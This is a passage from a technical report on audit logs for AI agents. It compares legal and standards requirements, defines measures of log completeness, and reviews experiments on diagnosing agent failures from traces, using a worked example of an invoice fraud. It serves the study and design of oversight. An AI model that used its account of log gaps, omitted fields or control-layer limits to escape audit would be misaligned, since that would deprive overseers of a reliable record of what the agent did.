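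The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft justifies this loose wording by arguing that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that relevance changes as needs and conditions change. A rigid list written in 2025 might well have missed the trimming step. But this argument supports revising the list regularly more than having no list. The open wording also leaves the first choice of fields to the party whose conduct an auditor may later examine.

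### Internet drafts on agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, circulates working documents called Internet-Drafts. Each lapses after six months unless renewed, and none is legally binding. Three of them deal directly with records of what agents do.

AIMS, the draft with the most institutional support, covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group has since adopted it under that short name. Its audit section requires tamper-evident records and is meant to let a reader reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authorization after the event.

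AIMS sets seven minimum audit fields. As Zhao points out, they include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A conforming record of the invoice could show that the agent requested a payment but omit the sum and the account number. By contrast, OWASP, a software security group, asks developers to log such arguments in its 2026 list of agent risks, which is also voluntary.

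AIMS is stronger on authority. It builds on OAuth, a common system in which an authorization server issues each permission as a "grant". A click on "approve" in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it is bound to a grant from that server. Zhao illustrates this with two invented emails. For the first, the server's log shows that a user approved a grant for the same recipient and attachment four seconds before the mail gateway logged delivery. For the second, the agent's log contains a confirmation under the same user's name, but the server's log has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the first email complied with the firm's policy and the second broke it.

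If a manager approved the invoice payment, the same test would require a grant that named the new account and the sum. AIMS doesn't require that much detail. In Zhao's example the firm's own policy does, and the accounts department would have to write its own policy. The grants would help an auditor establish part of what the agent could reach, but Zhao reports no minimum field for what a search returned or what the model was shown.

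**Agent Audit Trail.** The most concrete list of fields comes from Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual submission with no formal IETF endorsement. Every record must have eleven fields:

- identifiers for the record, the session, the agent and the preceding record;
- the time and the version of the agent software;
- the type of action, its details and its outcome;
- a trust level, which grades how well the agent has proved its identity;
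- a hash of the preceding record.

The details of a tool call must include the tool's name and a hash of the parameters. The details of a tool's response must include a hash of the response. The model's name and hashes of the input and the model's reasoning are optional. Sharif uses hashes so that the records hold no raw personal data.

This works better for the payment than for the search because the bank holds the sum and the account number. An auditor could use them to rebuild the parameters exactly as the agent sent them, hash them and compare the result with the hash in the log. Probably nobody outside the firm holds the search results, so the draft covers "returned", and optionally "shown", only if the firm has kept a copy.

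Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the draft is unreliable on the law. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the adopted paragraph instead lists the three purposes of logging. Sharif also assumes that the duties for high-risk systems start in August 2026, but that was the date for Annex III uses before the amendment. The March version of the draft was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

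*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses more on who writes each record than on its fields. It proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the entries. A separate auditing service would store them, because an agent's own log can't by itself settle a dispute with a third party. The draft is informational, so it wouldn't become a binding technical standard even if the IETF published it, and it expires on 19 November 2026.

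It has four types of record. For the invoice, an interaction record would hold the employee's instruction and any approval by a manager. An action record would hold the payment request as the bank received it, not as the agent reported it. A delegation record would show who gave the agent authority to pay and any limits on that authority. An authorization transition record would note each change in the agent's permissions, such as a new spending limit or a revoked right.

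The last type is unusual, and it is valuable because an auditor can read these records in sequence to work out the agent's permissions at any moment, including 10:02 on 14 March. But the agent could reach the memo only if it was also in the index at the time. None of the four types covers that, or deals specifically with how the harness assembled the context. The action record would prove that the bank received a request for 48,200 euros, but the agent's side would still have to supply the five documents behind it.

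### Logging conventions and guidance

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI probably influence logs more immediately than any of these drafts, because engineers can adopt them through their existing tools. The conventions are voluntary, and with their default settings, which leave out prompt content, they reach neither "returned" nor "shown". They reach both when every opt-in field is turned on, but an engineer can turn those fields off again and still comply.

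Guidance from a May 2026 meeting of scientists, companies and public bodies in Singapore recommends recording more. It advises agent developers to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep their records consistent.

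The guidance had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it is not binding. In the invoice example, following it would preserve the payment's arguments and, if "outputs" includes search results, the memo's position in the list. It is also the only text here that covers what was "used", though a model's written reasoning still wouldn't prove what caused the model to act.

NIST, the American standards agency, has two relevant voluntary drafts, but neither specifies a record of individual decisions. NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models, leaving whole AI systems to future work, and NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluation. Zhao has proposed to NIST that developers document the exact version of each tool's definition alongside the model. After the loss, an investigator could use that documentation to find out which inputs the payment tool could accept on 14 March, but not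 which inputs it received.

### The instruments compared

The table leaves out the NIST drafts, which contain no fields for decisions, and prEN 18229-1, which has the provider determine which events to log. "None" means the instrument's list has no such field.

| Instrument | Action | Arguments | Authority | Model version | Information returned | Information shown | Reasoning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
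| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Events relevant to three purposes | None | None | None | None | None | None | At least six months |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Start and end of each use | None | People who verified the result | None | Name of database, not full results | Input that led to a match | None | At least six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Requests, outcomes, errors | None | User identifier where privacy permits | Component identifier | None | Outlier inputs trigger an entry | None | Long term only where law requires |
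| AIMS | Required | Not in the minimum | Required | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Agent Audit Trail | Required | Hash | Trust level; human override optional | Agent version; model optional | Hash | Optional hash | Optional hash | Rules vary by type of system |
| Auditing architecture | Required | Request as the service received it | Required, with changes over time | Through optional evidence about the software running | Service outcomes | User prompts | Agent decisions, in no set form | Separate store |
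| OpenTelemetry | Tool name | Opt-in | None | Model name | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in, if part of the reply | None |
| Singapore guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Under separate advice on identity | Under separate advice on identity | Outputs | Inputs | Recommended | None |

The drafts written for agents are most exact about permission. This suits the security problem that several of them were meant to address, in which an agent acts without authority or under a false identity. The accounts agent had authority to pay invoices, and its identity was never in doubt. It paid a fraudster because a warning returned by the search did not reach the model. In the columns for information returned and shown, most of the instruments have a hash, an optional record or nothing. None has a field for what the harness discarded.

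The instruments in the table cover "reachable" only slightly better. The biometric minimum identifies the database, and the auditing architecture tracks permissions, but none of the instruments requires an operator to preserve an index's contents as they stood at the moment of a decision.

The AI Act is the only law in the table, and outside biometrics it sets a minimum retention period without specifying what to retain. For now, a firm that wants its agent's search results recorded must require this in its own policy or in its contract with the vendor.

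## How can completeness be defined so that it can be tested?

A firm that requires logging in its own policy or in a vendor's contract needs a way to tell whether a log meets the requirement. "Keep complete records" can't be tested as written, because no log contains everything. An auditor can test completeness only against a reference point, and recent papers propose four: a list of fields, a claim that the records should be enough to settle, the things a reader should be able to do with the records, and a decision that someone should be able to recompute. A log that is complete by one of these may be incomplete by another.

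According to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if the answer is the same for every history that would leave that record. For example, a log with no field for approvals can't settle whether a manager approved a payment, because the log would look the same either way.

Janssen gives an example of two agents in one organisation, one that can read a room of confidential deal documents and another that can send messages to a trading desk. A log that lists the read and the message would look the same whether or not confidential information reached the desk. To show whether it did, the record must classify the source and the destination and link the message to the material it drew on. Janssen argues that both features are necessary but doesn't claim they are sufficient, since the entries could be false.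 Janssen's report describes a planned experiment with expert panels but has no results yet.

### Completeness against a list of fields

Nian and colleagues compare the log with the steps that the agent actually took. Let $S_{rel}$ be the steps in a run that matter for policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the log. The action coverage rate is the share of those steps with at least one recoverable field:

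$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

Record fidelity looks only at the covered steps, $S_{cov}$. For each one it takes the fields needed to reconstruct the step's outside effect, $F_{obs}(s)$, and averages the share that survive:

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

Suppose that a manager did approve the invoice payment, and that the run had five relevant steps with four needed fields each.

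| Step | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the index | Time, query, results, index version | Time, query | 2/4 |
| Manager approves | Time, manager, account, sum | No entry | Not covered |
| Pay the supplier | Time, sum, account, bank's confirmation | Time, sum, confirmation | 3/4 |
| Post to the ledger | Time, sum, invoice number, ledger code | All four | 4/4 |
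| Email the supplier | Time, recipient, text, attachment | Time | 1/4 |

Four of the five steps appear, so action coverage is 0.8. Record fidelity is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.625. A log with only a time for each of the five steps would score 1 on coverage and 0.25 on fidelity, so an auditor needs both numbers.

Neither number shows which questions an auditor can answer from the log. Suppose the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list. An auditor can't check whether the agent followed that rule from this log, because the account number is missing. If the log had the account number but lacked the ledger code, its fidelity would still be 0.625, but the auditor could check the rule.

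Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Each rule has required fields and a set of steps whose entries could help to decide it. If any required field is missing from all of those steps' entries, the verdict is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. They also measure the share of a firm's rules that can be decided from the record. Suppose the firm has three more rules: no payment may exceed 50,000 euros, a person must approve any payment to a changed account, and each payment must match a ledger entry. Two of the four rules, the spending limit and the ledger match, can be decided from the log above, so it scores 0.5.

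The paper concedes that the proposition isn't deep, since it defines a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all recoverable. The definition is a little too strict for some real rules. If a payment must both stay under 50,000 euros and have an approval, a payment of 60,000 euros breaks the rule whether or not the log has a field for approvals. The proposition's converse also fails. A log might hold the account number for one payment and the approver's name for another, so that every required field appears somewhere but neither payment can be judged.

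A more basic problem with action coverage is that its denominator counts steps that happened, including any the log omits. An auditor who had only this log would see four entries and might well calculate 4/4. To get the true figure of 4/5, the auditor would need another source, such as the manager's own approval system. Nian and colleagues also leave each deployment to choose its relevant steps and passing scores, and offer no guidance on what score is good enough. A firm that counted only the payment as relevant would have perfect coverage. Their examples of relevant actions don't include trimming by the harness, so a log could score 1 on both metrics if it listed the memo in 11th place but didn't record that the harness cut the list to five.

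### Completeness against a claim

Zhao asks what it takes to check a statement about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". The statement becomes auditable once someone specifies four things, before anybody reaches a verdict:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period covered;
3. the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
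4. the decision rule.

The list adapts the conditions that practitioners check before accepting an assurance engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000. In Zhao's example, the statement about emails becomes a claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm in March with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for one recipient.

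The records come from the agent, the authorization server that issues the grants, and the mail gateway. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any email in scope broke the policy. It is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao works through five states of the evidence.

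| Evidence | Finding for the email | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, with an approval step and no limit on recipients | None | Undecidable |
| All three logs agree, and the server logged a person's approval before delivery | Complied | Every other email still needs a match |
| The chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | Violated | Contradicted |
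| The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable | Cannot be supported |
| The gateway shows a fourth email that the signed agent log lacks, sent from a shared account | Undecidable | Cannot be supported |

The lost log shows why the decision rule has to include completeness. Nobody can find a grant for either the email sent during that hour or the email with only a chat confirmation. The second email is a violation because the server's log was complete for the period when a grant should have appeared in it. The first may have had a grant that was lost with the log. Support is harder to establish than contradiction, and Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't establish support if the agent could have omitted a violation.

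For the invoice, the records needed depend on the claim being checked. Checking that "every payment in March matched an invoice and stayed below 50,000 euros" requires the bank statement and the invoice file, but no record of any search. A firm could also claim that, before each payment to a changed account, the model's context contained every fraud warning in the index about that supplier. Checking this would require dated copies of the index and of each context, and the missing memo would disprove it. But unless somebody had thought of that claim before 14 March, the harness might not have kept those records. Investigators usually ask questions that nobody wrote down in advance.

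Zhao constructed the email case for teaching, ran no agent, and says that it measures nothing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) reports measurements, but of its own format. It checks whether different kinds of evidence uniquely determine each of 12 claims from agent evaluations. Transcripts and outcomes determined none of the 12, because they left out information such as private state and the rules of the evaluation. A transaction receipt with its contents opened determined six. Removing any one of 13 groups of fields from the full evidence left at least one claim undetermined. For these claims, at least, records chosen with the claim in mind worked better than a full transcript.

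### Completeness against a reader's needs

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from what a reader does with a record. A decision record is sufficient if its contents are true and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain the outcome;
- tell what others may rely on it for;
- re-derive it, or see why that is impossible;
- challenge it.

The paper concerns decisions that give an official status to something still in doubt, such as a disputed label in a dataset. The definition is not specific to AI, but it fits a payment to a newly changed account well enough. Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses, and the table pairs them with possible answers for the invoice.

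| Question | Uses that need it | Possible answer for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | An employee asserted that the invoice was payable to the new account |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, limit reliance | The account had just changed |
| What material did the decider consider? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Five named documents |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The accounts agent, under delegated authority |
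| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The payment policy, with the sum below the limit |
| What status resulted, with what scope and duration? | All four | Approved for this one payment |
| What does the status not establish? | Limit reliance | That anyone confirmed the account with the supplier |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Limit reliance, challenge | The account belongs to the supplier |
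| Can someone re-derive it? | Re-derive | In part, because the model's output may vary |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The finance office, if the account is disputed |

Brandes applies a removal test to each of the ten questions, keeping it only if a record that answers just the other nine would fail at least one of the four uses. For example, if the invoice record omitted what the approval did not establish, a clerk might take the payment as proof that somebody had verified the account and send the next payment there too. The test supports including each question, but it doesn't prove that the ten are enough. Brandes acknowledges this, and also that the questions were written with an existing schema in mind. No study has yet tested whether readers do better with records that answer all ten.

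The question about material is the most relevant to the memo. A truthful answer lists the five documents, so the record could be sufficient under this definition even if it contains nothing about the warning. Only someone who already knew about the memo could notice that it was missing from the list and challenge the payment on that ground.

Brandes then tested how much of this a machine can check, using a schema from their own earlier work. The test used three invented records and 164 variants of them, each variant with one deliberate defect.

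| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required top-level property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| A relation between fields broken, such as a rule citing unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

The schema caught all 51 deleted properties but none of the other 113 defects. Three further checks caught those, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so that result was guaranteed. The schema's detection rate of 51 in 164 reflects the mix of defects chosen for the test and can't be used to estimate its detection rate on real records.

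The near-empty record is better evidence because one example is enough to show that a log entry can pass validation and still contain very little. Brandes reduced each value in a record to the emptiest that the schema allowed, which left all 19 fields that should carry the answers blank. The record specified no claim, rule, scope or route of challenge, but it still passed validation.

Banning blank fields helps only somewhat. The five example records supplied with the schema passed all the checks, yet they used the same stock text on how to bring a challenge, whether the subject was a data label or a piece of software. Brandes found similar problems in 25 real statements from a public EU database, in which online platforms give reasons for restricting content. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in a field meant for the facts. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item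 fell under the rule, although the database has a field for this. The sample is small, and a language model assigned the grades, which Brandes then checked.

Two more constructed records show what such checks can miss. One falsely describes a split vote on a label as unanimous. It passes every check and reads convincingly, and only a comparison with the labelling platform's log would expose it. The other truthfully records a mistake. A change was made before a clinical trial began, but the system applied a rule about changes made after the start. This record also passes, but a reader can find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the dates listed. Brandes doesn't require a sufficient record to describe a correct decision, but the record should let someone else discover that the decision was wrong.

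### Completeness as the ability to recompute a decision

Faramesh is a control layer that stands between an agent and its tools and decides whether each requested action may go ahead. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes how it first rewrites the request in a standard form $A$, so that two differently worded requests for the same payment become identical. It then applies the policy $P$ to that action and to the relevant state of the system $S$, such as the total spent that day:

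$$d = \text{Eval}(A, P, S)$$

The decision $d$ is to permit, defer or deny, and the same inputs always produce the same decision. If a manager approves a deferred payment, the approval becomes part of $S$ and the function runs again. The stored record has seven parts: a sequence number, a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the state, the decision, the time, and a hash of the preceding record. Fatmi calls a record complete if someone can use it to recompute the decision and detect tampering, without access to the agent's reasoning or the systems that carried out the action.

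This definition can be tested directly. For the invoice payment, an auditor would load the request, the policy in force and the state at 10:02, run the function, and check whether it returned "permit". The decision record in *Brain API* allows a similar check without the policy. In *ClaimReceipt*, all 600 records from fixed procedures matched exactly when recomputed. Another 792 records, from runs associated with a language model, matched from the stored raw offer onwards, but the check did not regenerate the model's text.

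Fatmi writes that replay needs no data beyond the record itself, but the record contains only hashes of the action and the state. Replay therefore also requires someone to have kept the originals, and the paper makes it optional to store them in the system.

The choice of state also limits which new policies an auditor can test later. Fatmi presents replay as a way to test past actions against new policies. After the loss, the firm might want to know how many earlier payments a rule about recently changed accounts would have stopped. If the old policy never looked at the date of an account change, the stored state may not include it, and the auditor couldn't apply the new rule. A record that is complete for the policy in force can therefore be incomplete for testing a new one.

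Faramesh's log is designed to exclude prompts, the agent's reasoning and the execution of the action. For the invoice, an auditor could learn from it why the control layer allowed the payment, but not why the model requested it. The memo would affect the recomputation only if the policy checked for fraud warnings, because the result of that check would then be part of $S$.

### What the exact context can and cannot settle

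None of these definitions separately identifies what a record must contain to account for the model's own step. The argument below is this report's own.

Take one call to a fixed model with weights $\theta$ and known settings $\sigma$, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The model receives the context $c$ and draws its output $a$ from the distribution $\pi_{\theta,\sigma}(a \mid c)$. Let $e$ be any other fact already settled before the call, such as the text of the memo or the order of the search results. The model receives $c$ and nothing else, so $e$ can make a difference only by changing $c$. Once $c$ is given,

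$$P(a \mid c, e) = \pi_{\theta,\sigma}(a \mid c)$$

The exact context, the model version and the settings therefore determine the probability of every possible output of that call. Adding the other 39,995 documents to the record would not change those probabilities. A record of those three items is complete for answering how likely this model was to request the payment, given what it received.

The result holds only if the recorded context is exactly what the model received, including anything the provider added. The settings must cover everything that affects how the output is sampled, such as a required output format, and the provider must not have changed the model without changing its version name. Even then, the context, settings and model version determine only the probability of each output. If the model would request the payment nine times in ten and ask for confirmation otherwise,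 the record still needs the actual output to show which happened. These conditions also don't guarantee that anyone can re-run the call in practice.

Even under perfect conditions, this record wouldn't settle the audit. Suppose that in one history of 14 March, the memo is the 11th search result and the harness cuts it. In another, nobody ever wrote a memo, and the 11th result is an old delivery note. The top five documents are the same in both, so the context, model version, settings and output can all be identical. But the firm may have held a warning that its agent should have found in the first history, and it certainly didn't in the second, so by Janssen's condition the record can't settle whether it did.

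Many different indexes and result lists can produce the same five documents, so an auditor can't tell from the context what was lost. With the full list of results, the auditor could distinguish these two histories, and with a copy of the index from 10:02, they could check whether a better query would have put the memo near the top.

Even those records don't show how thoroughly the firm had to search before making such a payment. A written policy might specify that, but otherwise somebody has to judge.

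### What a machine, a reader and an outside record can each check

Brandes distinguishes between checks that a machine can run on the record, judgments that need a reader, and facts that need outside evidence. The same distinction works for the other definitions.

| Reference point | A machine can check | A reader must judge | Outside evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Whether each logged step has its required fields, and which rules lack one | Whether the firm listed the right steps and fields | Whether the log omits any steps |
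| Claims | Whether logged actions match grants and meet the policy | Whether the precise claim is a fair version of the public statement | Whether the records cover every action in scope |
| Uses | Whether the answers are present and consistent | Whether they are specific enough to use | Whether they are true |
| Recomputed authorisation | Whether the action, policy and state yield the recorded decision | Whether the policy covered the risks that mattered | Whether the tool carried out that action, and whether any action bypassed the control layer |
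| The model's output distribution | Whether the context, model version and settings are on file | Whether the context was adequate for the decision | Whether the model received exactly that context |

The machine checks can run on every payment overnight, while a reader can examine only a sample, and outside evidence depends on a bank or a model provider cooperating. A firm will therefore be tempted to report the overnight results as its measure of completeness. But every machine check could have passed on 14 March, because a schema can require the five documents without requiring the list they came from.

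## Should a record hold everything available or a selection?

If the firm's schema had required the full list of search results, the record would have shown the memo in 11th place. Nobody asked for that field because, before the loss, nobody had a reason to care about results the harness threw away. The firm could keep everything instead of choosing fields, but "everything" could mean all that the agent was shown, all that its searches returned, or all that it could have reached. The cost of a full record depends heavily on which of these the firm keeps.

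### Arguments for keeping everything

Investigators ask questions that nobody anticipated. In early March, the firm's engineers might have listed the fields they needed to catch duplicate invoices and failed transfers, and they would probably have left out the cut-off of five. If the harness had stored everything that passed through it, an investigator in April could still have examined the cut-off.

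However, the contents of even a supposedly full record depend on where somebody places the recorder. A tool that copies every model call would preserve the five documents in full but miss the other fifteen, so the firm would have made a selection without noticing.

Another worry is that the audited firm usually chooses what to record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was good, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events in favourable categories, or falsified entries. A firm that chooses its own fields can similarly shape the record in its favour in advance, without falsifying anything.

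If a regulator, a buyer or an insurer writes the list of fields to record, the firm can't leave an awkward one off. Full recording doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the firm's harness also writes the full record and could drop an entry.

A firm that stores too much can also delete the surplus later, but if the harness didn't store the context at 10:02, the firm may have no way to get it back. This is probably the best argument for a full record, but deleting a log doesn't help people if someone has already stolen their bank details from it. The argument is also mostly limited to the context and the search results, since the bank still holds the sum and the account number.

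### Arguments for a selection

An agent's log gathers material from many systems. The accounts agent's log includes names, bank details and private emails, and a tool call may contain a password or an access key. OpenTelemetry warns that its message fields are likely to contain personal data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that rich logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them.

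Restricting access to the log helps, but thieves can still target it, so keeping secrets out of the context is better. The harness can hold an access key and attach it only when it executes a call, so that the key never appears in the model's input or in a log of that input. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies the same idea to personal data. In its worked example, an agent requests a financial report, and the control layer rewrites the request so that identifying fields arrive as stand-in values and even a complete copy of the agent's context would contain no names.

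Large records are hard to read as well. AI agents took roughly 17,600 actions in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the developer Brian Kuan in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Reading one action a minute without a break would take a person about twelve days. This is mainly a reason to show each reader less, which a firm can do without storing less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends a common record of actions from which the operator derives a separate view for each purpose. A compliance officer might see the approvals and sums for March, while an investigator sees the full record of one payment.

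The same paper adds that a verdict stays undecidable if it depends on a fact missing from the record, however long the record is. For example, a long tool history may not show who could retract a message.

### How much storage a full record takes

Storage is cheaper than it first appears, provided the harness stores repeated text only once. Suppose a run has $n$ model calls, the first context has $c$ tokens, and each later context repeats the one before it and adds $d$ more. Storing every context whole takes

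$$nc + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens, while storing each piece once takes $c + d(n-1)$. With 200 calls, a first context of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, the totals are 21.9 million and 209,000. The first is about 105 times the second, and the ratio grows with the length of the run.

The table compares these totals with the storage needed to preserve the whole document store. It assumes 4 bytes per token and, for illustration, an average of 2,000 tokens per document.

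| What the firm stores for one run | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece of context once | 209,000 | 0.84 MB |
| All 200 contexts, each whole | 21.9 million | 88 MB |
| One copy of all 40,000 documents | 80 million | 320 MB |
| A copy of all 40,000 documents at every call | 16 billion | 64 GB |

A firm with 1,000 such runs a day would accumulate about 16 terabytes in six months if it stored every context in full, but about 150 gigabytes if it stored each piece once. *Hearsay* (2026) reports a similar but smaller saving for coding agents. Snapshots of each run's file took 7.61 times the space of the agent's own record when stored raw, because two of the three harnesses tested rewrote the whole file at every step. Removing the text that each snapshot shared with the start of the previous one reduced this to 1.95 times.

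The sum assumes that the context only grows. If the harness drops, reorders or brings back old passages, the record also needs an ordered list of the pieces in each call. With a 32-byte identifier for each piece, the lists for all 200 calls would add only about 0.64 MB at most. Summaries take more space, because each one is new text that the harness must store in addition to the text it replaced.

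For text, at least, storage cost is a poor reason to leave out what the model was shown, though it is a good reason not to copy the whole store at every call.

### Versions, hashes and pointers

A versioned store, which keeps every dated version of each document, can preserve what the agent could have reached while avoiding those repeated copies. After the first 320 MB, the store grows only when documents change. If 200 documents change each day, it grows by about 1.6 MB a day, however many payments the agent makes.

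An auditor would also need the permissions from that morning, and the search engine's version and settings to test whether a better query would have found the memo.

The record of a payment can then refer to documents instead of copying them. A pointer is an address, such as "document 3127, version 4". A content hash, commonly 32 bytes long, shows whether the text at that address has changed since the harness received it. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a system can recognise repeated context and store it once.

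Both depend on somebody keeping the original. If the firm deletes the memo in May under its ordinary document policy and nobody has saved a copy, the record proves only that the search returned some document in 11th place. An auditor couldn't tell from the record whether that document was the memo or something irrelevant, such as an old delivery note.

A firm that relies on pointers therefore has to keep its documents for as long as its payment records, or copy the most important items into the record when the agent acts. The 20 returned documents would take about 160 kB at 2,000 tokens each.

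### Experiments with full and partial records

Several groups have measured how well a reader can find the cause of a failure when given different amounts of the same record. In most of these tests, the reader is another language model and the tasks come from benchmarks.

For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that answered research questions, carried out web tasks or fixed software. A program between each system and its model copied every request and reply. Three experienced developers then read the complete traces and marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, they marked the missed check as the decisive step.

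The team gave the traces to a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps, and then removed parts of the information.

| Information given to the reader | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata, such as the agents' configuration and code | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is the relative gain from 17% to 30%, so even with the full record, the reader chose the wrong step in about 70% of cases. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one system, Magentic-One, where the reader located 8% of the failures that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. The developers' own first readings agreed only moderately on the step, so part of the error may reflect real ambiguity.

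The inputs matter because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each component received. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an older benchmark whose logs contained only outputs. They judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of these failures.

The experiment's "full" traces contain what each component was shown and, where the system exposed them, the raw results of tool calls, but not everything the component could have reached. For the invoice, such a trace would hold the five documents, probably the list of 20 results, and the code that cut it to five. The experiment is good evidence for keeping those items but provides no evidence for preserving the other 39,980 documents.

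*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) repeated the comparison on 218 of these traces with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found none of the decisive steps when the content was blanked out and between 9.6% and 24.3% of them when it was present, although the researchers had cut the middle out of long requests.

They also built synthetic runs in which they knew the exact cause of any failure. Each run had to update one particular record. In the faulty runs, an early component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and nothing visible went wrong until a later component followed it. The models read each of these runs in several versions, from the full trace down to a bare list of events.

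The reduced versions were almost useless for finding the cause of a failure. With a version that kept only basic fields compatible with OpenTelemetry, the models noticed nearly every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time, mostly blaming the step where the damage appeared. With the full trace, they located the origin 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. An operator who turned on OpenTelemetry's opt-in content fields might keep more than this reduced version did.

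A selection could nevertheless do as well as the full trace, or better. In a follow-up on 144 faulty runs, Zhu and Pu kept four groups of fields:

- who acted, and in what kind of step;
- the content of each decision;
- where the references came from and led to;
- the expected and actual results.

Every model then found the origin at least 86.1% of the time. The weakest, Qwen 3.7 Max, had found it in 40.3% of the same runs with the full trace. Removing the decisions from the full trace reduced all five models' accuracy to zero, while removing the tool inputs and state changes left four of them at least as accurate as before. Extra detail about later events can apparently make a model less likely to find the cause.

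Zhu and Pu chose these fields knowing what kind of fault they had planted, but a firm writing its schema before a loss doesn't know what fault to expect. Their result also supports storing more than a reader sees at once, because an investigator can filter a full trace later but can't add decisions that nobody recorded.

They also tested large records that lacked the fact needed to identify the cause. They built pairs of runs with different causes and removed fields until the two records were identical, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. No model named a cause when little information remained, but when a lot remained, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and two other models in every case. A long log that lacks a crucial fact may therefore mislead an automated auditor more than a short one would.

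Two other studies compare smaller records. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), the agent's final answer alone was enough for a complete diagnosis in 14 of 216 failed runs, and the linked record of the run added information about the failure in 202. *CascadeLedger* (2026) compares the share of faults that a checker found using records of different sizes. With a 184-byte summary of each request, the checker found none. With a 2,074-byte ledger, it found 99.8% of the faults that had left a sign in the log, but none of those whose cause the log omitted. Adding paired replays brought the total to 2,248 bytes and let the checker find 99.8% of the second group too.

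These figures combine the effect of storing more with the effect of checking more, so they don't show how much the extra storage contributes by itself. A plain log of 1,168 bytes also scored zero, because nobody ran any checks on it in that condition. Still, the figures suggest that two kilobytes of well-chosen data can be very useful when the designer knows which faults to expect.

### Recording only what an assurance question needs

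*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, Nokia Bell Labs, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for a deliberate selection. The proposal starts from the questions an operator must be able to answer after a failure, such as whether somebody authorised an action and whether a retry repeated its effect. For each service, the operator writes a profile of what the system must check, record and be able to recover. The system then keeps the required records in a "context capsule". Nian and colleagues similarly propose recording actions relevant to policy, not every internal state of the model.

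The capsule normally records in a compact mode. When warning signs appear, such as repeated retries, stale information or a missing result, a controller switches it to an enriched or forensic mode for a limited time. The controller uses separate thresholds for switching up and down to avoid rapid changes between modes. If storage runs short, it may drop optional detail but never the records that the profile makes mandatory.

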